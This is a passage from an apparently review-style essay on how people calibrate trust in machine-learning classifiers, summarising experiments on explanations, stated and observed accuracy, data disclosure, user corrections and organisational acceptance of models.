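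This is good evidence that explanations cannot hide obvious failure. It is weaker evidence about the classifiers that worry auditors, which usually look accurate. Anyone who can read a tweet will notice when a classifier gets almost every one wrong. The law students in the bail experiment saw no such run of mistakes, and a misleading explanation convinced most of them.

People's behaviour also conflicted with the trust they reported. They reported the most trust in the classifier that was right 97% of the time and gave no explanations. Yet by Papenmeier's behavioural measure, they trusted it less than the same classifier with truthful explanations, and less than even the classifier that was right 3% of the time. The measure was based on how often people gave up a correct label for the classifier's wrong one. In each set of 15 tweets, the worst classifier made at least fourteen mistakes, but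 the best made at most one, so any result for it depends on at most one tweet per person. The conflict may therefore come from the measure rather than from a real gap between what people say and do.

### Trust that follows the latest prediction

Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, had a better chance of observing reliance because their classifier was wrong half the time. They asked 74 people to review its labels for 160 photographs of everyday subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. People rated their trust after each photograph and kept or replaced the label. The researchers cropped and blurred half of the photographs to make mistakes harder to spot.

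| Label and photograph | Average trust (0–100) | Labels that people kept |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, clear photograph | 72.1 | 86.9% |
| Correct label, unclear photograph | 51.3 | 60.2% |
| Wrong label, unclear photograph | 36.1 | 31.3% |
| Wrong label, clear photograph | 23.6 | 6.6% |

Whether the label was correct had by far the largest effect on trust. The researchers also tried three ways of displaying the classifier's confidence in its labels. None changed trust significantly, although half of the participants liked the most detailed display best.

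The table also shows how much the value of watching a classifier depends on being able to judge its answers. People kept correct labels 80 points more often than wrong ones when the photographs were clear, but only 29 points more often when they were unclear. People usually want a classifier's help with cases they find hard to judge, which are also the cases where they learn least from watching it.

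The researchers asked people to rate their trust in the classifier over the whole session, not in the latest label. Yet average trust differed by almost 50 points between correct and wrong labels on clear photographs, while a rating based on a long record should barely change after one more photograph. People seem to have rated the latest prediction, so the result is weaker evidence about how they would judge the classifier as a whole.

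### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Someone choosing a classifier often has an accuracy figure from its developer and a brief experience of using it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how people combine the two. In three experiments, almost 3,800 participants read about two people on a speed date and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. After 20 dates, they saw how accurate they and the model had been, then judged 20 more.

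In the first experiment, the model was right on 80% of the first 20 dates for every participant. The researchers told some participants that its accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and gave others no figure. These figures were all true, because the researchers had built four models that differed in overall accuracy but made the same predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment.

Before the feedback, people who had read a high figure switched to the model's answer more often when they disagreed with it. The stated figure explained 6.1% of the variance in how often people switched before the feedback and 1.4% after it. Reported trust followed the same pattern.

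The second experiment compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. When the model was right on all of the first 20 dates, people who had read the higher figure still followed its predictions more. When it was right on only 55% of them, the stated figure no longer made a significant difference.

In the third experiment, the model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates, depending on the participant, and then made identical predictions for everyone on the last 20. People who learned that the model had done better in the first half followed it more in the second, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. The stated accuracy also had an effect, probably because 50% and 90% are further apart than the figures in the second experiment.

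So observed accuracy reduces the influence of a stated accuracy figure but doesn't remove it. This does not show that watching matters more than inspecting, because nobody in these experiments saw an explanation or any other information about how the model worked. Participants were also given only a percentage for 20 cases and not told which individual predictions were right, which is closer to seeing a second accuracy figure than to watching the model make mistakes.

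In the first experiment, even people who had been told that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it more after learning that it had been right 80% of the time. Yin and colleagues think that people compare the model's accuracy with their own, not only with the stated figure, since only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model. However, people who had been told that the model was 90% accurate and then observed 55% accuracy did not follow it more, even if they had done worse than it. The researchers suggest asking people to make some predictions of their own before they use a model, so that they know how much they need its help.

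They also warn that people may give a few observed cases too much weight. A model that is right on 16 of 20 cases could have a long-run accuracy from about 58% to 92%. The researchers had measured the 90% figure on 500 other people. If the 20 new cases are of the same kind as those 500, the best estimate combines both samples, which gives 466 right out of 520, or 89.6%, so the observed 80% should hardly matter. If the new cases differ from the old ones, the 90% figure may be irrelevant, and the 20 cases are the only direct evidence. Users therefore need to know where the accuracy figure came from as well as how high it is.

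### First impressions among experts and novices

The effect of watching also depends on when the mistakes occur and who is watching. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a species label and a highlighted region as the explanation. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Half of the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs. The analysis covered 55 people who had studied entomology for at least a year and 56 who knew little about it.

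The order strongly affected the experts. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the mistakes appeared. Those who saw the mistakes first began with low trust, which rose only slightly when the labels became correct. Only 8 of these 27 experts said their trust had increased, and 11 said they had never trusted the system. One noticed the improvement but said the early misidentifications had been "too scandalous". At the end, both groups had seen the same 40 labels, yet their average trust and estimates of the system's accuracy differed.

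The novices trusted the system too much in either order and overestimated its accuracy. They could not tell that most of the labels were wrong, and nobody told them.

The explanations may have added to the novices' trust. An entomologist on the team, rather than a real classifier, wrote the labels and highlighted the parts of each animal that she would use to identify it. Novices therefore saw a sensible explanation beside every wrong label, and no group saw the labels alone for comparison. Nourani and colleagues suggest introducing systems with a mixture of correct and incorrect examples. This would keep experts from judging a system on an unlucky start, and would help novices if someone pointed out the mistakes.

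A mixture of good and bad examples had little effect in the skin-lesion experiment. However, those examples showed how confident the classifier was, and participants did not learn which of its later predictions were wrong.

### Accuracy on similar past cases

A user who cannot judge a classifier's answers could rely on a record of its past performance. This record is usually an overall accuracy figure, but people may not know how to use it. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies can make an accuracy figure easier to understand without necessarily improving how people use the system.

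*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing doctors how well a system has done on past cases like the current one. The recommendation is based on a 272-person experiment outside medicine, reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). Participants used census information, such as age, education and job, to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. A classifier with 80% accuracy helped four of the five groups.

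| What people saw besides the census information | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.0% |
| The classifier's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Its answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| Its answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

To find similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict when the classifier would be right or wrong. The tree grouped people by their census details, and the display showed the classifier's accuracy for each group. For example, a participant might read that the classifier was 80% accurate overall and 82.5% accurate for similar people. The tree was only modestly accurate, telling right predictions from wrong ones 66% of the time on data with equal numbers of each.

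Compared with people who had no classifier, people made significantly better decisions when they were shown its accuracy on similar people or its confidence scores, but not when they were shown its overall accuracy. Both groups that improved also did better than the classifier would have done alone. However, people shown its accuracy on similar people did only 2.5 points better than people shown just its answer. That difference is about one and a half times the standard error, so it could be due to chance.

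The classifier was wrong on eight of the 40 people. The researchers had chosen these cases so that its accuracy on similar people was low for four of them, which was a useful warning, and high for the other four, which was misleading. Compared with participants who saw only the classifier's answer, those who also saw this accuracy figure had 45% lower odds of following the classifier when the figure was low and 88% higher odds when it was high. Participants evidently used the figure even when it misled them.

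This contradicts Wang's claim that accuracy on similar cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". In those cases, seeing that accuracy figure made people more likely to accept the error than seeing no figure. Confidence scores did somewhat more harm, but Behzad and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant.

Wang also suggests that calibration develops "through exposure rather than explanation", because people made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the system. But all four groups with a classifier had the same exposure to it. They judged the same 40 people after ten practice cases, learned after every decision whether they had been right, and differed only in the figures they saw. If anything, the result counts against relying on exposure alone, since people who saw only the classifier's answers got feedback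 on all 50 cases and did one point better than people without a classifier.

### What a short trial cannot reveal

These experiments measured trust and reliance. Deciding whether to deploy a classifier is harder, because a trial may be too short to include the failure that matters. If a classifier fails on 1% of cases, a trial of 15 cases has an 86% chance of including no failures. Fifteen correct predictions in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

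A longer trial solves that problem, but it doesn't expose a spurious correlation that holds throughout the trial. If every wolf in the trial stands in snow, a classifier that detects snow will look excellent after 15 photographs and after 15,000, just as it does when judged by test accuracy.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the choice of cases. Suppose that 70% of classifiers are sound, as in the earlier example, that sound ones are right on 95% of cases in real use, and that the classifier on trial gets 14 out of 15 right.

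| Flawed classifiers in the trial | Chance that this classifier is sound |
|---|---|
| Right on 70% of cases, because the trial uses cases from real use | 97% |
| Right on 94%, because the flaw affects few cases | 69% |
| Right on 95%, because the spurious feature holds throughout | 70% |

In the first row, a trial of 15 cases is more informative than the stronger of the two inspections, which raised the chance to 91%. In the other two rows, the trial provides almost no information. For example, the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers would make about one mistake on 15 held-back messages but about six on 15 web pages, enough for anyone who knew the right answers to notice.

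Supporters of watching can reply that people often miss these faults during inspection too, as clinicians did when they saw heatmaps that highlighted bone instead of lung. An experiment on hiring strengthens the reply. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants and an AI system's suitability score for each. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40% lower than they should have been. People trusted the system more when its scores were accurate, and they deviated more from the inaccurate scores, which they noticed by comparing them with the CVs. Inspecting the system's explanations had little effect on how people used the accurate scores, but it made them correct the inaccurate ones less. The system gave numerical scores instead of categories, so the size of the effect may not carry over to classifiers.

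The reply shows that inspection is unreliable, but it doesn't make a short trial any better at finding a hidden flaw. A trial misses a spurious feature when all of its cases share that feature, but an explanation can still reveal it. A trial on the right cases can then measure how much harm the feature will do in use, which the explanation doesn't show. For example, someone who finds a heavy weight on "george" in a spam filter knows to test the filter on other people's mail and see whether the weight causes mistakes.

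## What moves people from caution to acceptance

People may accept a classifier because of what they found when they inspected it, or because of a cue that didn't depend on what they found. The law students in the bail experiment relied mostly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender, and the people who judged speed dates relied partly on how often the model had been right. Both groups were responding to information about the model, even if some of it was misleading. Studies of data scientists suggest that people often accept a model for other reasons, such as the look of a chart or the reputation of the software that drew it.

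In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists inspect a classifier and then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. The classifier used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants inspected it with one of two widely used tools.

### Generalized additive models and SHAP

A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

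score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(weekly hours) + …

A generalized additive model (GAM) adds together curves that each depend on only one feature, so anyone can plot them. The curves can take any shape, so a GAM can be as accurate as more complex models. The plots show the classifier itself, whereas LIME's explanations show a simpler model that approximates it.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) explains the predictions of a model that people can't read directly. It scores each feature's contribution to a prediction using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose a classifier gives a typical person a 20% chance of a high income. The chance is 30% if the person has a degree, 40% if the person is married, and 70% if both are true. Adding the degree first raises the chance by 10 points, and adding the marriage then raises it by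 40. In the other order, the marriage adds 20 points and the degree adds 30. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the degree scores 20 points and the marriage scores 30, which add up to the full rise from 20% to 70%. Combining the scores from many predictions gives an overall ranking of features.

Kaur and colleagues could not run SHAP on a GAM in a reasonable time, so they used it to explain a set of decision trees instead. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate, at 90.7% for the GAM and 90.4% for the trees.

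### A spike at age 38

The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built six such problems into the sessions with the 11 participants, who worked at a large technology company.

| Problem | How it appeared in the session | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" listed as different kinds of work | 1 of 11 |
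| Redundant features | Education recorded in two features | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped into broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question about whether the classifier would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | A request to improve the classifier by studying 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. This average overstates how well they did, because most of the successes came from the last two rows, where the question itself raised the problem. Participants noticed the other four problems, all faults in the data, only 11 times out of a possible 44, or about one per participant, even though the researchers had asked about each affected feature by name. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 and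 their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

People can see a fault and still accept it, as some participants did with the missing ages. The altered records made a high income look much more likely at exactly 38, and the charts showed a spike there. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, saw that the result agreed with SHAP and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the fault was in the data, so a test on the same data was bound to agree with the chart.

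In the bail experiment, the explanations misled people by leaving out what the classifier used. Here the charts correctly showed the effect of the fault, but most people either overlooked it or found a way to make sense of it.

### Scrambled charts and readiness to deploy

In the survey, 100 people saw the real charts and 97 saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least influential features appeared most important. If acceptance depends on what the charts show, the second group should have been less willing to deploy the classifier.

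People who saw scrambled charts were less confident that the classifier was reasonable, especially if they used the GAM. But they found the explanations just as reasonable as people who saw unscrambled charts did, were no more likely to voice suspicions, and gave similar ratings of readiness for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds thought the classifier was ready, 14.2% were neutral, and 18.3% rated its readiness low.

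With about 100 people in each group, the survey would probably have detected a moderate effect on readiness (around 0.4 standard deviations) but could have missed a smaller one. More importantly, as in the husky and bail experiments, nobody judged a classifier trained on clean data. The respondents also had nothing at stake and might have been more careful with a classifier they were responsible for.

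In an unplanned analysis, Kaur and colleagues also looked for what predicted the readiness ratings. People who had used machine learning for longer, or who read the charts more accurately, gave lower ratings. People who found the explanations more reasonable gave higher ones, with each extra point for reasonableness on a seven-point scale associated with 0.37 points more for readiness. Some of this link may come from people who give high ratings to everything. That habit can't explain the link between accurate chart reading and lower ratings, because the researchers tested chart reading with questions that had right answers.

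### The reasons people gave

The survey asked people to explain their readiness ratings. The table combines their answers with remarks from the 11 observed sessions.

| What moved people towards acceptance | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Good performance figures | A respondent thought the numbers seemed good and would "deploy it and see if it works" |
| Intuition from past projects | Most people who gave high ratings relied on it, and some would simply ask a customer to trust their judgement |
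| A plausible story | A respondent reasoned that widowed people earn more because they are likelier to inherit |
| Agreement with prior belief | A respondent approved of the top features as reasonable and saw little sign of ethnic or gender bias |
| The presence of charts | A participant had never seen a model displayed this way and trusted the tool more for being "very transparent" |
| The tool's popularity | A participant assumed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right" |

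Kaur and colleagues do not report how often most of these reasons came up, so the list doesn't show which matter most. People also do not always know why they reached a judgement. The scrambled charts are a partial check, because a reason that applied equally well to them can't have depended on what the charts showed. One respondent, shown a scrambled explanation of a prediction, decided that a college education, a full-time private-sector job and a marriage pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense".

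Most people also did not understand the charts. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score measured on charts of single predictions, and only 1.9% could for the other charts. About half misunderstood the charts completely. People may still be reassured by having a chart even if they don't know what it measures.

People who gave low ratings usually had a specific concern. One asked what was happening with the 37- and 38-year-olds. Another objected to marital status as the top feature and asked whether a bank should approve loans for married people but not single ones. A third wanted an overall test score and confidence intervals before considering deployment. Respondents did not need much experience to notice problems. One with two months of machine learning experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years of experience saw no red flags in scrambled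 charts.

### Novices who studied the charts and experts who skimmed them

More experienced people gave lower readiness ratings in the survey, but a later study suggests that they are not always cautious about the right things. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 experts and 11 novices explore data about Titanic passengers, with SHAP charts of a model that predicted who survived. They used a test of AI knowledge and an interview to classify participants as experts or novices. All were between 21 and 30, so even the experts were fairly early in their careers.

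Novices built their analysis around the charts. They read the tutorial closely, returned to the same charts several times and assumed SHAP's scores described the model accurately. Experts began with their own hypotheses, looked closely at one chart of each kind and skimmed the rest. Many experts did not trust SHAP because they couldn't work out how it calculated its scores, so they wrote their own code instead.

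Novices then answered 80.9% of ten questions about the model correctly, compared with 74.2% for experts, so the experts' scepticism gave them no visible advantage. Both groups were similarly confident, at 5.95 and 6.1 out of 7. The gap in scores is less than one of the ten questions and slightly smaller than its standard error, and the questions favoured people who had studied the charts, so it is not good evidence that novices understood the model better.

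Part of this scepticism was misdirected. Several experts noticed signs of bias in the results and blamed SHAP, when the problem lay in the data or the model. Only two distinguished the tool from the model and recognised that the charts had helped reveal the problem. An expert who blames the tool may discard it and keep the flawed model.

The novices' trust had its own risks, because someone who misreads the charts can still feel that a prediction confirms their reading. One novice read the charts as showing that women were more likely to survive. Another recalled that men were, and then judged that a single prediction agreed with that pattern.

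Naqvi and colleagues studied trust in explanations and did not ask whether anyone would deploy the model. Their study shows that doubting an explanation is different from doubting a classifier, and that experience may increase one kind of doubt without increasing the other.

### Ready-made charts and the "good enough" answer

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, use bounded rationality to explain why data scientists settle for such a superficial reading. This is the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people make decisions with limited time, information and mental capacity. They often "satisfice", or stop at the first option that seems good enough, instead of searching for the best one. Data scientists may therefore accept a clear chart as a good enough answer before they begin to investigate properly.

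To test this, the researchers gave 119 machine-learning practitioners the same census task, with two of the earlier faults still in the data. One group had a standard programming notebook without an explanation tool. The others had either static charts or an interactive tool that let them change a person's details and see the new prediction.

| What people had | Minutes to answer five questions | Correct answers | Effort (1–7) |
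|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 19.7 | 59.2% | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 44.2% | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42.4% | 3.5 |
| Interactive tool with a GAM | 3.3 | 40.9% | 4.5 |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 4.6 | 41.7% | 4.7 |

Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%. People with explanation tools scored barely higher. Many of their mistakes came from choosing the answer that looked most obvious on the chart.

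The group without a tool still had some access to explanations through hints, code for some basic measures of feature importance, and a link to software for explaining single predictions. Its members read more documentation and wrote more code than the others, which accounts for much of the extra time they took. The experiment therefore suggests that people learn more when they have to work for an explanation than when they receive it ready-made, not that explanations are useless. The interactive tool also took more effort to use than the static charts, but people spent that effort on operating the tool and did not get the same benefit.

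The people without a tool were also more conservative about whether anyone could use the data and the model in practice. Across all 119 people, those who answered more questions correctly tended to give lower ratings for practical use (a correlation of −0.28). This fits the 2020 survey, in which better chart readers were less willing to deploy. However, the group without a tool also scored higher, so the correlation may partly reflect the difference between groups.

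Experience with explanation tools did little to prevent satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. People with more hours of experience were slightly less likely to choose the visually obvious wrong answer, but experience explained only about 9% of the variation in how often people made this mistake.

### Disclosing the training data

The census faults came from the data, and a description of the training data might have revealed some of them more directly than a chart. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) tested whether such descriptions affect trust. They showed 27 people four imaginary systems and told them how the developers had collected the training data, whom the data covered and what errors it contained. Two systems, which recommended bail decisions and recognised facial expressions, had data with obvious problems such as small samples and an unbalanced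 mix of people. The other two, which assessed university applicants and recognised speakers, had fairly balanced data.

On a scale from 6 to 42, median trust was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for the others. People also found the balanced systems fairer. Participants with a background in machine learning did not differ significantly from those without one. In interviews, 22 of the 27 participants said that the content of the disclosure had affected their trust. The other five trusted the systems more just because there was a disclosure, and one of them gave the reason "because they released this information".

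This result is more encouraging than the one with the scrambled charts, since most people responded to what the disclosure contained. People can also understand that a sample is small without learning to interpret a SHAP score. But the flawed data always belonged to the same two systems, so some of the difference in trust may reflect dislike of automated bail decisions or of facial analysis. Nobody judged the systems without a disclosure, so we can't tell whether disclosure lowered trust in the systems with flawed data, raised trust in the others, or did both.

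Disclosure can also make people doubt a classifier for poor reasons. One participant lost confidence after reading that the developers had used Mechanical Turk, a service that pays people for small online tasks, to process the data. The participant had imagined a clever algorithm doing that work. Human labelling is a normal way to prepare training data, and people can tell little about the data's quality from the name of the service.

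### Letting users correct the classifier

People may also accept a flawed classifier because they expect to improve it. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments, recruiting 180 people for each. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. The classifier was 76.5% accurate on test emails in one experiment and 94.4% accurate in the other. Both experiments varied whether participants saw the three most influential words in each email as an explanation, and whether they could correct the labels or suggest better words.

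With the weaker classifier, explanations lowered trust and made people less willing to use it. Letting people correct labels or suggest words raised their trust, and letting them suggest words also made them more willing to use the classifier. The classifier did not change during the experiment, so better performance can't explain these increases.

The extra trust was partly reasonable. Smith-Renner and colleagues had told participants that their corrections would be used to update the classifier after the 20 emails. When they applied the corrections after the study, accuracy rose to 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with suggested words. But 53% of the people who had given no corrections also expected the classifier to correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong. Some thought such programs improve simply by running.

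Explanations had no clear overall effect on people's trust in the stronger classifier or their willingness to use it, but they discouraged people from using the weaker one. This supports the view that inspection exposes bad classifiers, although the comparison is indirect because the two experiments had different participants.

The difference between the tasks may explain why content mattered here but had so little effect on readiness in the census survey. Almost anyone can tell whether an email is about hockey, and participants identified the correct subject more than 90% of the time. They could see both the classifier's mistakes and the irrelevant words behind them. In the census survey, people had to interpret an unfamiliar score before they could object to anything.

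### How organisations come to accept a model

In companies and hospitals, acceptance usually involves several people, and some of them never inspect the model. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. In organisations that used explanations, the readers were mostly engineers checking a model before deployment. The engineers looked at explanations of single predictions, and no interviewee reported using explanations of a whole model in deployment.

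Organisations generally judged an explanation by whether it agreed with subject experts. If it didn't, engineers investigated. This is a sensible way to catch a clue like "george", but it works less well when the experts are wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. The misleading explanation that most law students accepted in the bail experiment would have passed this check, because it listed the features they wanted to see.

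Some organisations provided explanations for reasons that had little to do with any particular model. Bhatt and colleagues found that senior managers promoted explanations to satisfy the organisation's AI principles, and that providing one sometimes became a formality. Financial companies had stricter procedures. Their models had to pass an internal audit, and the regulations they followed call for continued monitoring and comparing predictions with actual outcomes.

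For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies. Nearly all wanted explanations to increase trust in a model, and many said that convincing colleagues often took priority over convincing themselves. A few implied that including an explanation reassured others because it signalled "due diligence", regardless of what it showed about a given decision.

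Trust could also carry over from one model to the next. A data scientist in banking described using charts and regular contact to win over internal auditors and lawyers. The team could then choose models more freely and faced less demanding monitoring. This is reasonable if the earlier models performed well, but a later, flawed model would also meet less scrutiny. Another interviewee, a design manager, worried that people who see confident colleagues rushing ahead tend to join them, so that each new project rests on assumptions nobody has checked.

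Three of the interviewees worked in healthcare. One, who was building a model for intensive care units, doubted that doctors would ever use a model without explanations. Doctors had named five things they always look at and wanted these displayed with the prediction. This display may suit doctors' work better, but it is evidence about the model only if the model relies on those five things. A physician on another project held feedback meetings about every three weeks and, besides overall accuracy, checked for catastrophic errors such as failing to treat a critically ill patient.

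The interviews by Hong and colleagues show what practitioners think persuades people to accept a model, but not how often this persuasion leads to good decisions. Most interviewees built models themselves, and the researchers recruited them through acquaintances and referrals. The researchers did not track how well the accepted models worked.

### Which triggers carry information about reliability

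By Bayes' rule, a trigger should raise confidence in a classifier only if it occurs more often with sound classifiers than with flawed ones. The table shows the results of this test for the triggers from the survey, the experiments and the interviews.

| Trigger | When it is evidence of a sound classifier |
|---|---|
| Good performance figures | When the test cases resemble those in real use |
| Intuition from past projects | When the person learned how those earlier classifiers performed after deployment |
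| A plausible story | Rarely, since people can find one for scrambled charts |
| Agreement with prior belief | When the belief is correct and the explanation is faithful |
| The presence of charts | Never by itself, since the software draws them for any classifier |
| The tool's popularity | Never by itself, since the same tool explains good and bad classifiers |
| Disclosure of the training data | When the contents are good, or when developers with poor data are less likely to disclose |
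| The opportunity to make corrections | Only for future versions, and only if developers use the corrections well |
| Colleagues' confidence | When the colleagues checked the classifier independently |

A popular tool may well be more reliable than an obscure one, which is a good reason to believe its charts but not a reason to approve the classifier they describe. Even if the participant who trusted SHAP because it was publicly available was right about the tool, they may have been wrong to be reassured by a chart with a spike at 38.

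The reasons for caution also differ in whether they are evidence of a fault. The spike was direct evidence of one. A missing test is a reason to run the test before deciding, not evidence that the classifier is flawed. An objection to using marital status may have nothing to do with reliability, because marital status may predict income very well. Someone can reasonably refuse to deploy an accurate classifier because it uses a feature unfairly.

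Plausible stories are weak evidence mainly because people invent them after seeing the chart. If 70% of classifiers are sound, and people can find a convincing story for 90% of the sound ones and 85% of the flawed ones, finding a story should raise confidence that a classifier is sound only from 70% to 71%. The data scientist in banking interviewed by Hong and colleagues used a better method and asked clients at the start of a project which variables they expected to matter. People can't change a recorded expectation to fit the chart. If the charts matched such expectations for 80% of sound classifiers and 40% of flawed ones, a match would raise confidence from 70% to 82%.

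## Whether stated confidence matches decisions and reliability

Two-thirds of the people surveyed about the census classifier rated it ready for deployment, but none of them had to deploy it. Much of the evidence on inspection likewise records whether people say they trust a model or would use it, but not what they then do. Stated trust could predict what a person will do, and it could also indicate how reliable the classifier is. It may do only one of these. For example, someone can act as they said they would and still be wrong about the classifier.

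Earlier experiments suggest that people may not act on the trust they report. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the model's weights reported more confidence in it but followed it no more closely. In Papenmeier's study of offensive tweets, the trust people reported conflicted with their behaviour.

### Rain forecasts, loans and adjusted probabilities

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, changed the probabilities that a classifier reported and measured both trust and decisions. They started from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risks. According to this theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula describes the distortion:

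w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is how likely the event feels, and γ sets the strength of the distortion (at γ = 1 there is none). The researchers adopted an estimate for Americans of γ = 0.71, at which a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. They therefore applied the formula in reverse, because a 79% chance feels like 79% only if the display shows about 90%.

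In one task, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw a predicted chance of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their answer. Each loan carried a bonus or penalty of up to 10 cents. Everyone judged 20 cases, learned the outcome of each and rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7. Each person saw one of five versions of the predictions.

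| Version | Probabilities on display |
|---|---|
| Raw | The neural network's own |
| Calibrated | Adjusted to match how often the event happens |
| Calibrated and corrected | Calibrated, then made more extreme to suit people's perception |
| Raw and corrected | The network's own, made more extreme |
| Random | Similar to the calibrated and corrected ones, but with outcomes drawn at random |

Calibration cut the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans, but it barely changed how closely people's decisions tracked the predictions. When the correction for perception was added to calibration, decisions correlated more strongly with the predictions than under any other version. For loans, however, the advantage over the version with the correction but no calibration was not statistically significant.

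Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four versions with real outcomes. Only the random version was rated noticeably lower. The ratings therefore reflected the difference between a useless model and a useful one, but not a change that affected what people did.

With only 30 or 35 people per version, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. The stronger correlation may also come from the wider spread of the more extreme probabilities, which tends to raise a correlation even if people respond to each percentage point as they did before. Nizri and colleagues measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, not whether the decisions were good, so someone who closely followed an overconfident model would score well.

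Other evidence suggests that differences in stated trust between people are related to differences in their behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, participants who trusted the AI system more were more likely to follow its recommendations. They also used its explanations slightly more often, though trust accounted for only about 7% of the variation. A trusting person may therefore follow a model more than a sceptical person does, even if a new display changes both people's decisions without changing the trust they report.

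Trust can also affect how closely people inspect a system. One fact-checker wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If people choose how much to read, a link between close inspection and low trust could mean that either one caused the other.

### Whether people trust the better classifier more

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to imagine choosing a system to recognise handwritten digits. Everyone first compared two models by their accuracy figures. One scored 99% on one set of images but 80% on a second set used for validation, while the other scored 95% and 90%. The second model is the better choice, because a large drop suggests a model has memorised its examples. People rated both models on qualities such as reliability and trustworthiness, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). The better model averaged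 2.37 and the worse one 2.95.

Of these participants, 100 then compared another pair of models using a visual explanation called Unsupervised DeepView. It plots every image in a data set as a point, coloured by whether the prediction is certain or uncertain, and shows a few example digits of each kind. Both models had the same stated accuracy. The model intended to look better had fewer uncertain points, and the digits it was uncertain about were badly written. That model averaged 2.91, and the other averaged 3.51.

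Stated trust was therefore higher for the better model in both comparisons. If the differences between people's two ratings follow a normal curve, about 76% of people favoured the better model in the first comparison and 70% in the second. The two comparisons used different pairs of models, so this gap doesn't show that figures work better than pictures. The ratings also don't show that people would have rejected the worse models, since the worse model in the first pair still scored on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint, 3.5.

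The second comparison is weaker evidence about reliability than the first because the better model also looked more certain, and a classifier can be certain and wrong. A classifier that detects wolves by their snowy background might be certain about almost every photograph, so it would look excellent on such a map. The result shows that people read the display as intended, but not whether their trust would have matched the model's reliability if the display had missed the fault. In the skin-lesion study, people's trust depended only weakly on the cases they saw.

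Newen and colleagues combined an overall view with individual examples in their experiment and did not test one against the other. When asked what they had relied on, 36 people named the number of certain or uncertain points and 29 named the individual examples. The researchers recommend providing both. However, the visual explanation did not produce significantly more trust or satisfaction than the accuracy figures alone.

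### Trust in individual predictions

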